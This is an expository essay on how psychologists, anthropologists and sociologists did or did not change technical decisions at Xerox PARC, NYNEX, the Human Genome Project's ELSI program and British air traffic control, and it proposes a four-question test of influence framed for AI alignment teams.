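# How technical fields took in social scientists, and what that means for AI alignment teams

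## How can you tell whether social scientists changed a technical field?

Engineers have worked with social scientists, meaning researchers trained in psychology, anthropology, sociology, economics or political science, for about a century. *A Moving Target* (Grudin, 2012) traces this practice to the psychologist and engineer Lillian Gilbreth, who studied factory work before the First World War, and to the Second World War, when simple flaws in aircraft controls and escape hatches led to thousands of casualties. Three later cases are documented well enough to study: human–computer interaction, user research in technology companies, and the program on ethical, legal and social implications within the Human Genome Project. In each case, someone paid social scientists in the hope of improving a technical project, but the funding alone does not show whether they changed any part of the technology.

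Human–computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers and designs systems for them, grew largely out of corporate laboratories. *Machinery for managers* (Schirvar, 2023) recounts from the archives that in January 1971 Allen Newell, an artificial intelligence pioneer consulting for Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), proposed a psychology group there with "substantial payoff (in dollars)". PARC set up the group in 1974. It also took on an anthropologist, Lucy Suchman, in 1979, according to MIT Technology Review. By about 1980 IBM, Bell Laboratories and Digital Equipment Corporation also had psychologists, and psychologists from industry dominated the program of the field's first CHI conference in 1983. The companies paid most of these people, who answered to the managers of the corporate laboratories.

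User experience (UX) research inside product companies is the same kind of work, done closer to the products being sold. An article from EPIC, a conference series on ethnography in industry, traces the change in job titles from "usability engineer" in the 1990s to "user experience researcher". Here too, the employer pays for the work. Practitioners quoted in *Why it's time for research to move beyond UX*, published by the software vendor Great Question, say that researchers often report to the head of design because companies hire designers first.

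The Human Genome Project mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. In 1988 James Watson, its first director at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), promised part of its budget to social questions. The NIH and the Department of Energy then funded a program on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). Most of the money went to university researchers, and a joint ELSI Working Group advised the two agencies and reported to their advisory councils. The program mixed social scientists with ethicists, lawyers and geneticists. Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022) report in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* that a planning group found very few sociological or economic analyses among the grants in 2000.

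Teams that work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend and value, have reason to care about these cases. They choose whose judgements to collect, how to ask for them and how far to trust the answers, and these technical choices rest on claims about people. Since a 2019 call for social scientists in AI safety, these teams have also faced the question of where to put social scientists, which the older fields answered in several ways.

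### Four arrangements

*A conjunctural analysis of the origins of 'embedded ELSI'* (Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues, 2024) sorts the genomics cases into research that runs alongside the science, a consultant model in which scientists ask outside experts for advice, and an embedded model in which ethicists or social scientists join the research team. For the genome program as a whole, the adviser that mattered was a standing committee. Companies add a fourth arrangement, an in-house research department. The four differ mainly in how close the researcher is to the decision and how free the researcher is to say something unwelcome.

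- Outside grants. A funder pays university researchers, who propose their own questions. Juengst (1996), in *Self-Critical Federal Science?*, defended this design from experience, having run the ELSI branch at the NIH from 1990 to 1994: peer-reviewed grants keep scholars about as far from government influence as public money allows. The same freedom lets them wander from the project's goals, and nobody on the technical side has to read what they write.
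- An advisory body. A committee meets from time to time and makes recommendations. The ELSI Working Group guided the grant programs and helped to develop policy options from 1989 to 1997, according to NHGRI's *The ELSI Working Group*, a page from the NIH's genome institute. It could not order anything. Hanna (1995) reproduces a blunt reminder that the group was no commission or regulator with power to exercise control. The official evaluators, in NHGRI's *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee* of 1996, found participants unsure what its main functions were and to whom it reported.
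- Embedded researchers. A social scientist or ethicist works as a member of the technical team and so hears about a decision while it is still open. Karabin and colleagues are wary of this one. In their history it emerged from efforts to contain the ELSI program, and it came with limits on what the researchers could study and by what methods.
- An in-house research department. The researchers have their own manager and serve several teams. PARC's psychology group was of this kind. So was the team at the software company Salesforce that Bandyopadhyay and Buck (2015), in *From UI to UX*, describe, which began with surface-level interface problems and widened its work to a full portfolio of user research. The department has colleagues and some continuity, but the employer can decide which findings to use. Suchman, looking back in *Consuming Anthropology* on twenty years at PARC, treats anthropology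 itself as something that corporate research consumes and remakes in the process.

User Interviews' *The State of User Research 2025* (2025), a vendor's survey of 485 researchers, describes company research as widespread but "embedded rather than independent", so a department on the organisation chart may in practice be researchers spread across product teams.

Social scientists who join a technical team may gain influence over details but lose the ability to question the project itself. They might get a default setting changed within days, but be unable to argue, as an outside scholar can, that the system should not exist. Testing this guess requires a definition of influence strict enough that some cases would not meet it.

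### The test

In the strict sense, social scientists changed a technical field if a named technical decision came out differently because of their work and stayed that way. A technical decision is a choice about what to build or how to build it, such as a design, protocol, data source, ranking rule, training method or release.

1. What was the decision? "Greater awareness of users" does not qualify. "A confirmation screen before the program deletes a file" does. An engineer should be able to find the thing in the product.
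2. What would the team have done otherwise? The best evidence is a plan that predates the research: a specification, a prototype, a budget line. A comparable team without a social scientist is the next best. Recollections come last, whether from an engineer who is sure the team would have got there anyway or from a researcher who is sure it would not.
3. Who had the authority to decide, and what moved that person? Someone other than the social scientist usually signs off on a design. That person may have acted for reasons of cost, law or taste and picked up the research afterwards as a justification.
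4. Did the change last? Surviving one release is not much. Surviving a redesign, or the departure of whoever argued for the change, is a good deal better.

In an invented case, a firm is writing software that schedules nurses' shifts. Under its March specification, the program will fill gaps in the rota automatically. A sociologist then spends six weeks on two wards and finds that nurses trade shifts among themselves to cover childcare, and that the head nurse records the trades on paper. In June the firm changes the design so that the program proposes swaps and the head nurse confirms them.

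The firm had to decide whether its product would make assignments automatically or propose them for confirmation. The March specification shows that it would otherwise have built automatic assignment, but a nurses' union had already complained about that feature in a rival product, so the sociologist can't take all the credit. The product manager had the authority to decide, and her note to the engineers cites the ward study. Two years later, hospitals asked for fewer clicks, and a new version made automatic assignment the default again. The sociologist therefore changed a technical decision, but only for two years. That conclusion would be the same if the firm had hired five more sociologists in the meantime and the ward study had been cited three hundred times.

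Real cases are rarely so well documented, and the hardest question is what would have happened otherwise. Research and technology often change together because something else is changing both. In their first PARC report, circulated in December 1976, the psychologists based their models of the computer user on data from one highly skilled secretary. They added computer scientists as subjects before a journal published the work in 1980. In their 1983 book, they stated expressly that the user was not the operator of a machine. Between the report and the book, executives had begun to shift typing from secretaries to middle managers, and computer makers wanted those managers as customers. Schirvar, working from the group's internal memos, concludes that the psychologists changed their picture of the user in response. Someone comparing only the 1983 book with the new office computers could easily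 have got the direction of influence backwards.

Some cases will remain unresolved. If no earlier plan survives and the people involved disagree, the social scientists' influence is unproven, though they may still have had some.

### Why the usual evidence misleads

Counts of output are easy to find but are weak evidence of influence. Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI scholars with thousands of articles, books and other materials, but the scholars could have produced all of these whether or not the genome project changed in response. Spending is weak evidence too. By 1993 the ELSI program had paid out more than $10 million, and by Juengst's account its only visible products were introductory conferences and a first wave of academic publications. He added that one genome researcher, Eric Lander, received as much in that year alone. This is a fair point about how much to expect of the program,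 but it isn't evidence of influence either.

Headcount is a slightly better measure, since companies do not usually keep paying people they consider useless. Great Question cites an estimate by the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen that the number of UX professionals grew nearly tenfold between 2010 and 2020. But many of those professionals are designers, and headcount does not show whether a company uses its researchers to choose between designs or to endorse a design it has already chosen.

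Patents are a better measure, because they can link research to other people's inventions. In *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023), researchers matched US patents to papers from the main HCI conferences and found that patents cite a high proportion of them. But patents disproportionately cite papers about systems, which are the least likely to be social science. The time between a paper's publication and its citation in a patent is also long and growing. The researchers acknowledge that other routes into practice, such as design patterns and open-source software, are much harder to count. A patent citation shows that an inventor, a lawyer or an examiner knew of a paper, but not that the paper changed the invention.

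Success stories at least name a decision, but the people telling them were often involved in the work. Juengst evaluated a program he had helped to run, and said so. Dolan, Lee and Cho assess thirty years of a program from which they all declare salary support. Bandyopadhyay and Buck wrote about their own team. Grudin, a participant in HCI, warns that histories by participants offer "rich insights and questionable objectivity". The best-known story credits Suchman's fieldwork with the green copy button on Xerox machines, but PARC's own account in UX Magazine describes the popular stories about its social scientists as both overstated and understated.

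Critics have interests too. Juengst observed that almost everyone who faulted the ELSI program for having no route to policymakers was arguing at the time for a new federal body on bioethics, and needed the existing program to look inadequate. Such testimony is still useful, but a statement against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight, and a document dated from the time is usually better evidence than a memoir.

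The four questions undercount the mistakes that social scientists prevented, because prevented mistakes leave little evidence. Repenning and Sterman (2001) named this difficulty in the title of their article on process improvement in companies, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. If a researcher talks a team out of a bad idea in its first week, there is no failed product to find, and perhaps no written plan either. The questions will miss such a case unless someone kept the minutes or the abandoned prototype. Anecdotes overcount visible successes, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

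### Influence on the technology and influence elsewhere

Much of what admirers of these programs cite is real influence, but not on the technology itself. Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI research with contributing to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 and to the evidence behind the Supreme Court's ruling against Myriad Genetics' gene patents. These are large effects on law, but they don't show whether anyone mapped or sequenced the genome differently. Juengst himself noticed that all four of the Working Group's priority areas (new genetic tests, privacy, discrimination and public education) lay downstream of the genome project.

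Dolan and colleagues also list better consent forms and NIH policies for sharing genomic data as outcomes. These count as technical influence only where they changed which samples scientists collected or which data they could use, rather than just the paperwork.

Scholarly fame is also different from change in a technical field. Suchman's 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions* got system designers fascinated with ethnography, the long, close observation of people in their own setting. Anderson (1997), in *Work, Ethnography and System Design*, calls the book a pivotal moment but doubts how much progress anyone had made in showing what value ethnography brings to design. His doubt is more telling because he was director of a Xerox research laboratory and sympathetic to this work.

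Not everyone thinks social research should have to pass such a test. Dolan and colleagues argue that it would be a mistake to require ELSI programs to show a direct impact on science or health policy. Juengst thought the program should build a body of knowledge and a community able to use it, because a single law or campaign would soon be out of date. This seems like the right standard for funding scholarship, but a program could meet it well without changing any protocol. A technical team deciding whether to hire a sociologist, and whom that sociologist should report to, needs to know whether the protocols changed.

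## What did psychologists settle in the design of computer interfaces?

Two decisions from the early years of computer interfaces come close to passing the test. Xerox had to decide whether to sell a mouse with its office computers, and the telephone company NYNEX whether to buy new workstations for its operators. In both cases, psychologists provided measurements of how fast people could work.

The methods came largely from the psychology group at Xerox PARC, where Allen Newell had brought two of his doctoral students, Stuart Card and Thomas Moran. Newell thought computer scientists had studied the machine's side of subjects like programming languages and neglected the human side. Human factors specialists did study people, but mostly by testing finished designs, and Card wanted to contribute earlier. In *The Mouse and the Desktop*, a chapter of Bill Moggridge's book *Designing Interactions*,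 he compares the "supporting science" he wanted to what structural engineering does for architecture. Psychologists would calculate roughly how well people would do with a planned system and run experiments only occasionally, as a check. The group asked PARC to give them ten years to develop this approach, and PARC agreed.

Card drew some of this from the classification of elementary movements that Lillian and Frank Gilbreth had earlier devised for industrial work. Schirvar found a 1975 memo in which Moran worried about the choice between "being psychologists or being time-study hacks".

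### The mouse

Bill English, Card's first boss at PARC, had built the first mouse in the 1960s at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), and he wanted to know whether it was better than the alternatives. In *Evaluation of Mouse, Rate-Controlled Isometric Joystick, Step Keys, and Text Keys*, Card, English and Burr (1978) tested it against three of them. The joystick drove the cursor faster the harder the user pushed, though the stick itself did not noticeably move. The step keys were four arrow keys around a home key. The text keys moved the cursor by a paragraph, line, word or character.

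Five Stanford undergraduates with little or no experience of computers took part, and the researchers excluded one who was far slower than the rest. On each trial, a page of text appeared with a word or phrase highlighted. The student hit the space bar, reached for the device, moved the cursor to the highlighted text and pressed a button. The targets were 1 to 16 cm away and one to ten characters long. Everyone practised with each device for 1,200 to 1,800 trials, by which time most had stopped improving, and the comparison uses the later trials.

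Once the hand had reached the device, positioning the cursor took an average of 1.29 seconds with the mouse, 1.57 with the joystick and 2.31 with the step keys. The text keys were slower than the joystick but faster than the step keys. Students missed the target on 5 percent of trials with the mouse, 11 percent with the joystick and 13 percent with the step keys. Four people is a small sample, but each did thousands of trials and the differences between devices are large.

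English could have stopped there. Card's complaint about such contests was that they did not explain why one device won, and that the results shifted with the circumstances. So he tried to account for the times with Fitts's law, a regularity that the psychologist Paul Fitts had published in 1954: the time it takes to point at something grows with the logarithm of its distance divided by its size. For the mouse, the best fit was

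T = 1.03 + 0.096 × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

where T is the positioning time in seconds, D the distance to the target and S its size. Take a single character, 0.246 cm wide, 8 cm from the cursor. D/S is 32.5, and adding 0.5 gives 33.0, whose base-2 logarithm is 5.04. Multiplying by 0.096 gives 0.48 seconds, and the constant brings the total to 1.51. Moving the character twice as far away adds only a tenth of a second.

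Adding 0.36 seconds for reaching from the keyboard to the mouse brings the prediction to 1.87 seconds. English and his SRI colleagues had reported 1.93 seconds for one-character targets in 1967. The match is a little less impressive than it looks, because Card and colleagues had to assume the distance in the older experiment.

The number that mattered most was 0.096. It is the extra time for each added unit of difficulty (each bit, in the language of information theory), and other laboratories had found roughly 0.1 for hand movements of many kinds, including pointing with a stylus. The bottleneck, then, was the user's eye and hand, and no cleverer gadget could do much about that. Card and colleagues put the possible gain from an ideal device at about 5 percent, even for a single character at the far end of the range. (Their sum treats the character as 1 cm wide. With the true width the gap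 is between 6 and 7 percent, so the slip does no harm.)

This strong claim about a product that did not yet exist has limits. It applies only to the part of the pointing time that varies with distance and target size. In the worked example, two thirds of the time is the constant 1.03, which covers gripping the mouse and pressing the button, and the researchers acknowledged that someone might shorten it. They also attributed the joystick's poor performance to the way it turned force into speed. Over 1 cm the joystick was about as fast as the mouse, and they thought a better one might match it at every distance. They had good grounds for saying that nothing would beat the mouse by much, but they had not shown that nothing could equal it.

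*Stuart Card*, a short biography from the Computer History Museum, calls Card's study "a major factor" in Xerox's commercial introduction of the mouse. By Card's own account in *The Mouse and the Desktop*, he took the results to Xerox engineers in El Segundo who were looking for a pointing device for a planned office system. They disliked the mouse because it needed a clear work surface, a cable and separate packaging. They kept interrupting him, and one asked why he hadn't tested eighty-year-old grandmothers. When he explained the theory, the room went quiet, and he won the argument.

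The dates fit the El Segundo story. Card, English and Burr (1977) first issued the study, under the same title, as a PARC report in April 1977. Xerox announced its Star office computer, with a mouse, in April 1981, according to the Star's designers in Byte (1982). But the story is a winner's recollection, and a biography of this kind may well rest on it too.

The mouse also already had support from an experiment that English ran at SRI in 1963, as the Computer History Museum's *Bill English* records, and early versions of the Alto, PARC's experimental personal computer, used a mouse he had developed. Explaining their choice in Byte, the Star's designers call cursor step keys "too slow" and unsuitable for graphics. That agrees with the experiment, though anyone who had used both devices might have said the same.

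Most likely, PARC's researchers would have wanted a mouse anyway, and the study helped them defend it against product engineers who could have dropped it. That would count as changing a technical decision, but the evidence makes it probable, not proven. The choice of the mouse certainly lasted, helped by people who were concerned with its cost. Invention and Technology's *The Making Of The Mouse* recounts that Steve Jobs of Apple wanted a mouse that cost $10 to $35 to make, when Xerox's was a $400 device.

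Smaller decisions about the Star are better documented. *Human Factors Testing in the Design of Xerox's 8010 'Star' Office Workstation* (Bewley, Roberts and colleagues, 1983) describes how Xerox's testing group compared six schemes for selecting text with the mouse's buttons. Average selection times ranged from 9.9 to 15.2 seconds. The group used the pattern of errors to devise a seventh scheme with two buttons. Selection with this scheme took 8.0 seconds, and the group judged it fit for the Star.

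Their tests of the drawing software are even more convincing, because we can still compare the new design with the earlier one. In the earlier version, one click selected the end of a line and a second click selected the whole line, and the Move key did different things in each case. Users kept getting it wrong. The designers had already fixed the number of keys on the keyboard, so they gave existing keys new meanings that applied while the user was drawing. In a retest with seven people, the average time per drawing task was 18 minutes with the old design and 9 with the new one. The new design went into the product. The testers are reporting on their own work here too, but an engineer could see the design change in the machine.

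### The telephone operators

The PARC group's larger aim was to make such predictions without running an experiment. Their method, GOMS, stands for goals, operators, methods and selection rules. An analyst picks a routine task, such as correcting a manuscript, and writes down what the user is trying to achieve (the goals) and the elementary steps available, such as a keystroke or a glance at the screen (the operators). The methods are practised sequences of steps that reach a goal, and the selection rules specify which sequence the user picks when several would work. In the simplest version, as Kieras's *A Guide to GOMS Model Usability* explains, the analyst predicts how long the task will take by adding up the times of the individual steps.

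In *Project Ernestine*, Gray, John and Atwood (1993) tried a more elaborate version on the telephone operators who answered when callers dialled 0 and put through collect calls, calling-card calls and the like. NYNEX, the parent of New England Telephone, was considering replacing the operators' workstations. By the company's rule of thumb, cutting one second from each call was worth $3 million a year.

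The new workstation seemed certain to save time. It filled the screen with information 0.88 seconds faster and removed at least one keystroke from most kinds of call. Gray and colleagues redid the sort of simple estimate that had raised NYNEX's hopes, counting 0.88 seconds saved on every call and 0.28 seconds for each keystroke removed. By this estimate, calls would be 4.1 seconds shorter and the company would save $12.2 million a year.

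Operators do several things at once, so adding up the times of their steps overstates how long a call takes. Gray and colleagues added up the steps of one videotaped calling-card call and got 17.85 seconds, but the real call took 13, because the operator was typing and reading while the customer talked. They therefore borrowed the critical path method from project management. The critical path is the chain of steps that determines the total time. Every other step has some slack, so doing it faster doesn't shorten the call.

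To build the models, they filmed experienced operators handling staged calls on the old workstation and chose one call of each of 15 types. They charted each call as a network of boxes, with lines showing which steps had to wait for others. They timed speech and hand movements from the film and took standard values for unseen steps from the psychological literature: 50 milliseconds for a simple mental act, 180 for an eye movement, and 290 for reading a short code. Then they redrew all 15 charts for the new workstation, using only the manufacturer's specifications and manuals. They left the operators' inefficient habits in the old charts but assumed textbook procedure in the new ones, which should have favored the new workstation.

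The charts still predicted that it would be slower, by 0.63 seconds on an average call, for reasons that anyone could trace along the lines:

- The new machine was quicker to fill the screen but 0.57 seconds slower to show the first line, and the operator needed that line to choose a greeting. Every call had to wait for it.
- On the calling-card call, the designers had removed two keystrokes from the beginning, where the operator had time to spare, and added one at the end, where nothing else was going on. One keystroke fewer made the call longer.
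- They had moved the key that ends a call from the far left of the keyboard to the right, close to the other function keys. The left hand could no longer travel to it while the right hand was still typing.

NYNEX had meanwhile arranged its own trial, independently of the models. For four months, 24 operators used the new workstation in a working office. The company matched them with 24 colleagues who used the old one and did not know they were in a study. The analysis covered more than 72,000 calls. The operators on the new workstation improved during the first month and then levelled off. Over the remaining three months, their calls averaged 0.65 seconds longer than their colleagues', after weighting for how common each type of call was. Each second added to the average call cost NYNEX $3 million a year, so the new workstation would have cost it almost $2 million a year. The company decided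 not to buy it.

The agreement between 0.63 and 0.65 is partly luck, because many of the models' errors cancelled out in the average. For single types of call, the models missed the true duration by as much as 63 percent, and they got the direction of the difference between the machines right for 12 types out of 15. Gray and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that NYNEX cared about the average. On that average, the models still correctly predicted which machine was faster, while the simple estimate did not.

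The models' contribution to the decision is harder to judge, since NYNEX would have had the trial results without them. According to Gray and colleagues, the results were so unexpected that people tended to blame the trial, until the models showed why the new machine had to be slower. Two of the three researchers worked for NYNEX, but their account is plausible. The company was largely convinced before the trial that it should make the purchase, and some people did argue that the operators would have caught up in a longer trial. But the charts showed that after the first weeks, further practice sped up only steps that already had slack.

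### Why the engineers listened

Newell and Card had argued in 1985 that psychology would help designers only if it could predict performance in numbers from a specification, before there was a working system to test. Both cases roughly fit that description. The results arrived before the choice was made, in units the decision-makers already used. NYNEX had put a price on seconds, so nobody had to persuade it that they mattered. Its engineers could also use a chart to estimate how much a particular repair would help. For one type of call, the model showed that displaying the first line as fast as the old workstation did would shrink the new machine's disadvantage from 4.3 percent to 1.4 percent.

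But doubters were persuaded when they could see why a design failed or succeeded, and measurements alone would probably have done less to persuade them. In Card's story, the engineers heckled the data but fell silent at the explanation. At NYNEX, people doubted a four-month trial until someone could say what caused the result. Bewley and colleagues admit that the Star's designers found videotapes of struggling users more convincing than "our dry numbers".

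### Narrow questions

The obvious complaint is that these psychologists succeeded by answering only narrow questions. GOMS works for practised people who do routine tasks and make few errors, a description that fits telephone operators much better than most computer users. Grudin, quoted by Schirvar, writes in his history of the field that the PARC models "did not address discretionary, novice use". Suchman later attacked the planning models of human action behind much of this work. Bewley and colleagues did not test whether icons are better than typed commands because they considered the question too vague, though it was surely the biggest one about the Star's interface. The Star then sold badly. Computers of its kind cost far more than an executive could justify spending on a secretary, a problem that pointing experiments could not solve.

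Some critics thought the narrowness was harmful as well as limiting. In 1981 three computer scientists accused Moran of controlling human behaviour for the sake of the computer's performance. He didn't answer the charge directly, but conceded that a powerful psychology of the user "could be used against, as well as for, the user". The Ernestine models cover how many seconds an operator's call takes, but not whether the job is bearable.

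When Gray and colleagues worked out what was holding up calls on the old workstation, conversation accounted for 64 percent of the time on average, waiting for the system for 16 percent, keying for 6 percent and reading the screen for 5 percent. A keyboard that took no time to use could therefore have saved 6 percent at most. NYNEX had focused on the workstation, but *GOMS Meets the Phone Company* concludes that an early GOMS analysis would have led to a redesign of the task instead. Gray and colleagues also suggested that a recording of the operator's own voice could give the greeting, saving about 0.39 seconds a call, or $1.2 million a year, and that the operator could use the time while a collect call was ringing to advise the caller to give a name first next time.

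So a careful answer to a narrow question can show that someone should have asked a different one, but this reply has limits. The better question at NYNEX was still about seconds per call, and the company had decided that seconds mattered before any psychologist arrived. GOMS could not answer questions where nobody had agreed on what to count, such as whether managers would want to do their own typing.

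## What did anthropologists and sociologists change at Xerox and in air traffic control?

Anthropologists first came to PARC because of questions much like whether managers would want to do their own typing. In 1976 Jeff Rulifson, a computer scientist who managed office research there, was unhappy with the models of office work that Xerox got from consultants. According to Suchman in *Consuming Anthropology*, he had been reading the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. He knocked on doors at Berkeley and found Eleanor Wynn, a graduate student, who took a summer contract. The next summer he placed three more Berkeley students in Xerox's branch sales offices for six weeks. Word processors had already caused trouble in offices, and Rulifson suspected that their designers had pictured one person at one machine and forgotten that office workers work together.

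The students reported that clerks had to make many decisions on their own, and that the office depended on good relations between staff, such as those in sales and customer service. Branch managers had worried that the visitors would catch their staff departing from official procedure. The group that sponsored the work broke up in 1980, and Suchman mentions no design that changed because of the report. She had, however, joined PARC through this work, as Wynn's assistant in the summer of 1978. Her own study of a photocopier became one of the most famous pieces of social science in computing.

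### The copier

Xerox sold its 8200 copier as easy to use, with a television advertisement in which a customer only needed to know to press the green start button. Customers then complained that the machine was too complicated, and PARC set up a project to find out why. Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator* recounts that in 1983 Suchman and the computer scientist Austin Henderson filmed colleagues at PARC trying and failing to make copies. These colleagues included eminent computer scientists such as Allen Newell, who had proposed PARC's psychology group, so nobody could still blame the complaints on office staff being unintelligent.

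Other researchers at PARC tried to solve the problem with an experimental help system, and Suchman studied people using it for her doctorate. The user first described the job on a screen, including the number of copies, whether they should be one-sided or two-sided, and whether the original was loose sheets or a bound document. The system treated this description as the user's goal, worked out the steps to reach it, and displayed instructions one step at a time. It could detect only a few events, such as a cover closing, paper arriving in a tray or a finger on a button. When it detected the expected event, it treated the instruction as followed and displayed the next one.

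Suchman had newcomers work in pairs so that they would talk about what they were doing. She then laid out the recordings in four columns. Two showed what the users said and did, with the few actions the machine could detect in one column and everything else in the other. The remaining two showed what the machine displayed and the designers' reason for displaying it.

Nearly everything a human helper would have used to understand the situation was in the first column. For example, a repeated instruction might mean "now do the same with the next page" or "that didn't work, try again". A person standing by would have seen the users' puzzled faces and explained, but the machine detected only that no button had been pressed. Some users took a normal display as a sign that they had made a mistake, and went looking for it. Others made a real mistake that happened to trip the right sensor, so the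 system led them several steps further before anything seemed wrong.

In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman concluded that the designers had wrongly treated a plan as a program that the user runs. She thought people consult a plan along the way and work out the actual steps from whatever they meet. Her example is a canoeist who studies the rapids from above and decides on a route, but once in the water relies on skill and responds to the current. A machine that has the plan and can detect only a few button presses will therefore lose track of what the user is doing as soon as something unexpected happens.

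The book's diagnosis of the help system is hard to fault, but how far its conclusion applies to other machines is debatable. The recordings show that one system with very few sensors could not follow what its users were doing. A machine with more information about its users' actions, and a plan it could revise, might not fail in the same way. The psychologists Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon made much the same argument in 1993.

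Cyborg Anthro Wiki's *Lucy Suchman* gives a simpler, popular version of the story. It credits her with the large green button itself, because she saw that business people did not need all those features. In other versions, the engineers watch her film and immediately invent the button. If the popular story were true, it would be an almost perfect case for the four-step test, with an identifiable part, engineers who changed their minds, and a result that lasted for decades.

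It is false. The copiers in the study already had the button, as PARC's account in UX Magazine explains. Suchman (2007), in *Anthropology as 'Brand'*, prints the emails in which she told a Business Week reporter, Spencer Ante, that the story was the opposite of the truth, since her contribution was "to question the green button's efficacy". She accepted that Xerox could improve the interface. But no interface, she argued, would spare people the work of making sense of an unfamiliar machine, and the button hid that work. Companies that sold machines as if nobody had to learn them were practising a false economy, and the workers who had to use the machines usually paid for it. (Her email places the copier's release in the late 1980s. That must be a slip, since the film dates from 1983.)

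Ante then asked Suchman whether any of her work at PARC had led to a new or better product, and asked for one clear example. Suchman quotes the question but gives no example. She treats the question as a sign that the reporter's idea of usefulness left little room for her work. Her complaint is reasonable, but the test also requires an example. Her findings bore most directly on whether Xerox should keep advertising complicated machines as effortless, and there is no evidence that it stopped.

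Her effect on researchers was much larger, though Anderson attributes part of the book's success to timing. Networked computers were replacing isolated workstations, designers were starting to build software for groups, and companies were wondering why their spending on computers had not made them more productive. Some of the new interest in how people work would probably have come without her.

### The repair technicians

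Julian Orr, another anthropologist at PARC and a former technician himself, studied the technicians who repaired Xerox's copiers on customers' premises. The company's manuals laid out each diagnosis as a series of branches, with error codes to look up, tests to run and parts to replace. Orr's book *Talking about Machines* (1996) is largely about what technicians did when the manual didn't solve the problem. Standing at the machine, often with a colleague, they swapped stories about earlier machines with similar symptoms until they had one that explained everything this machine was doing. They told the best stories again over lunch, so the whole crew learned about faults that one person had worked out, though to a manager the storytelling could easily look like idling.

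One small project came directly from Orr's fieldwork. *Design by Anecdote*, by Orr and Crowfoot, describes how they based the project on a single anecdote and then developed it with people in the field. The project gave technicians radios so that someone stuck on a machine could consult colleagues working elsewhere. Orr and Crowfoot, who worked in a Xerox group for knowledge-based systems, offered this as an alternative to the expensive "re-engineering" of work that was then in fashion.

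Eureka, the database of repair tips that people often trace to Orr, became much bigger, but it began as an expert system, a program that would run on technicians' laptops and help them diagnose faults. Whalen and Bobrow (2011), in *Communal knowledge sharing*, recall that their team at PARC built the program first and then watched technicians at work. The program covered known problems, which were already documented. Technicians needed help with faults that had no standard solution, for which they often invented their own.

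The team therefore built a system that let technicians write up their discoveries as tips and search for tips from others. Expert technicians checked each tip before it went in, a step that ServiceMax's *Xerox's Eureka 20 Year Old Knowledge Management Platform Still Performs* (2016) describes as crucial to people's trust in the system. In an example from KMWorld's *Best Practices Eureka! Xerox discovers way to grow community knowledge*, technicians in Brazil were about to replace a customer's $40,000 colour copier when they found a tip from Canada. They changed a 90-cent connector, and the machine worked. The tip also went back to the factory so that manufacturing could deal with the fault at its source.

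Xerox introduced Eureka in North America in 1996 and later worldwide. The fullest figures come from Tom Ruddy of Xerox, in destinationCRM's *Xerox's Field Techs Share Tips Globally*. Of the 19,000 technicians with access, about 15,000 were active and updated their copy weekly. Ruddy estimated that technicians recognised the problem at once on 80 percent of calls, and so probably used Eureka on the other 20 percent. He estimated that it saved about 5 percent of both time and materials per call. Over a year, Eureka would save about 150,000 calls, worth $6 million to $8 million.

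The sum comes to between $40 and $53 a call, or roughly $400 to $530 a year for each active technician. These estimates are modest, which makes them easier to believe, but they come from one company employee. *Eureka!* (2000), a notice in the journal Work Study, reports somewhat different savings for Xerox Europe. Xerox Europe saved 10 percent in parts and engineers' time, and repairs were 5 percent shorter when the engineer used Eureka for the diagnosis. The notice was published because Xerox had just won an award for the system.

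Figures like these also become exaggerated as people repeat them. ServiceMax, a field service software vendor, wrote in 2016 that Eureka, together with Xerox's mobile and knowledge systems, let technicians know immediately how to resolve 80 percent of calls, but according to Ruddy, those were the calls for which technicians did not need Eureka.

Eureka does well on the test even with the savings discounted. The team had already built a program that diagnosed known faults when it chose to build a shared collection of solutions to unknown ones, so we know what it would have built otherwise. The researchers state why they changed direction, and Xerox's service organisation then put the result into use. If ServiceMax is right that technicians still used it in 2016, the decision lasted twenty years.

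Orr's contribution is harder to establish. He had done his fieldwork earlier, at the same laboratory, and found that technicians pass on solutions by talking. Someone at PARC who wanted to help them would very likely have known this. But the builders of Eureka still set out to make an expert system, and they credit their own field visits with changing their minds. Perhaps Orr's work had made it easier for them to notice what they saw there. Eureka also left out much of what he described, since a tip gives the solution but not the half hour two people spend talking in front of the machine to work out what is wrong.

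It is also unclear how much credit social scientists in general deserve. Jack Whalen is a sociologist, but Daniel Bobrow was an artificial intelligence researcher, and their account uses "we" for both. KMWorld describes a joint effort of social scientists, computer scientists and technicians. Fieldwork clearly changed the design of Eureka, and social scientists probably contributed to that change, but Orr's personal contribution is unproven.

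### The control room

In Britain, sociologists at Lancaster University studied air traffic controllers, whose mistakes could kill people. In 1989 they wrote a report for the Civil Aviation Authority on the controllers' paper flight strips. They then joined the university's computer scientists to help work out the requirements for a new interface between controllers and the database of flights. In *Cooperative Systems Design*, Sommerville, Bentley and colleagues (1994) call this project an experiment. Hughes, Randall and Shapiro (1992) give the sociologists' account in *From ethnographic record to system design*.

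A flight strip is a slip of paper that represents one aircraft. *Artifact as an Audit Trail*, which summarises the Lancaster fieldwork, reports that each strip shows the flight number and airline, the planned route and destination, the height and a radio code. The control room had 16 suites, each with two controllers, two assistants and a sector chief, who could see each other's strips and overhear each other's conversations.

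A computer already printed the strips. People put them in holders and slotted the holders into a rack by hand, in the order the aircraft would reach a given point on their route. When controllers told a pilot to climb or turn, they wrote the instruction on the strip. Anyone at the suite could then read the state of the traffic from the rack, including changes a colleague had just made. A controller who foresaw trouble with an aircraft could push its strip out of line to remind everyone.

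The sociologists argued that sorting the rack by hand was part of the safety system, although to a software designer it looks like a chore that a computer could do instantly and without errors. To find the right slot for a strip, someone has to read it and compare it with its neighbours, and in doing so may notice that two aircraft are due over the same point at the same height within a minute of each other. If a computer sorted the strips, the rack would always be in order, but a strip for a new aircraft could appear there without anyone having thought about that aircraft.

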